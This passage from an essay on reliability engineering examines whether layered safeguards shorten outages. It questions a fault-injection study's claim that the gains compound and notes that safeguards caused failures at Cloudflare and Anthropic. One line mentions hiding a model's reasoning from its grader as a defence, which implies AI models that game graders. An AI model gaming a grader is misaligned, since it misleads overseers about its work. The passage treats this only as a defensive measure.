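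It is also uncertain how well the effects would carry over to real products. The abstract attributes them to experiments in which the researchers deliberately introduced faults. Paul and Nandy's conference slides describe such experiments on a six-component system, and also a comparison of matched incidents from systems with and without the defences. Researchers who introduce faults know what the defences are designed to detect, whereas the failures at Cloudflare and Anthropic surprised the people who had designed the checks. The comparison may overstate the benefit of the defences, because organisations that install several of them are probably better at running software in other ways too. The slides also give no false-alarm rate, which a company would need to know before letting a validator block its answers.

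In the same study, one defence alone shortened the average recovery time by at most 40%, while three or more together shortened it by 71%. Paul and Nandy say that the gains compound, but this can happen without the defences reinforcing one another. Three defences that each removed 40% of the remaining time would leave 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, a reduction of 78%. To reach 71%, each would need to remove only about a third. The figure therefore supports using several kinds of defence, but it doesn't show that some combination has a special effect.

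### Safeguards that cause failures

Every safeguard is another piece of software or another rule, and it can interact badly with the rest. A kill switch set off Cloudflare's outage in December, and an automatic job intended to replace a risky manual procedure set off the one in February. The feature file exceeded a limit that was there to protect the proxies' memory. At Anthropic, a workaround for one bug concealed another for eight months, and rules that protect customers' privacy slowed the investigation. As Surfing Complexity puts it, "all reliability features add complexity", and the new failures can be impossible to foresee.

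The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of safeguards. Seven safeguards form 21 pairs, and an eighth adds seven more. If each of the 21 pairs had a 1% chance per year of causing an incident, a company could expect about one incident every five years.

The same author nevertheless favours kill switches, and a rough calculation shows how Cloudflare's could have been worth having. The December outage affected 28% of traffic for 25 minutes, equivalent to a seven-minute outage of the whole network. If the kill switch had ever shortened a network-wide outage by more than seven minutes, it would have prevented more disruption than it caused. Cloudflare says it had used the switch successfully a number of times, but not how much time it saved, so outsiders cannot complete the calculation. Going without safeguards is also risky. The November outage happened when no such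 safeguard was in place, and the December one happened while engineers were still building the safeguards that might have contained it.

The objection is most useful as a reason to prefer defences that remove something. Anthropic replaced the approximate search for likely tokens with an exact one, which eliminated the faulty operation rather than adding a monitor. Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader removes an input. Cloudflare's teams removed dependencies that their services did not need, and if xAI had deleted its discarded instructions from the code, no update could have brought them back. Removal has its own risk, as Anthropic learned when it took out the workaround, and is sometimes impossible, since a shop's assistant needs its documents. Where a new safeguard is necessary, engineers can release it in stages like any other change, which Cloudflare did not do with the kill switch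 on 5 December.
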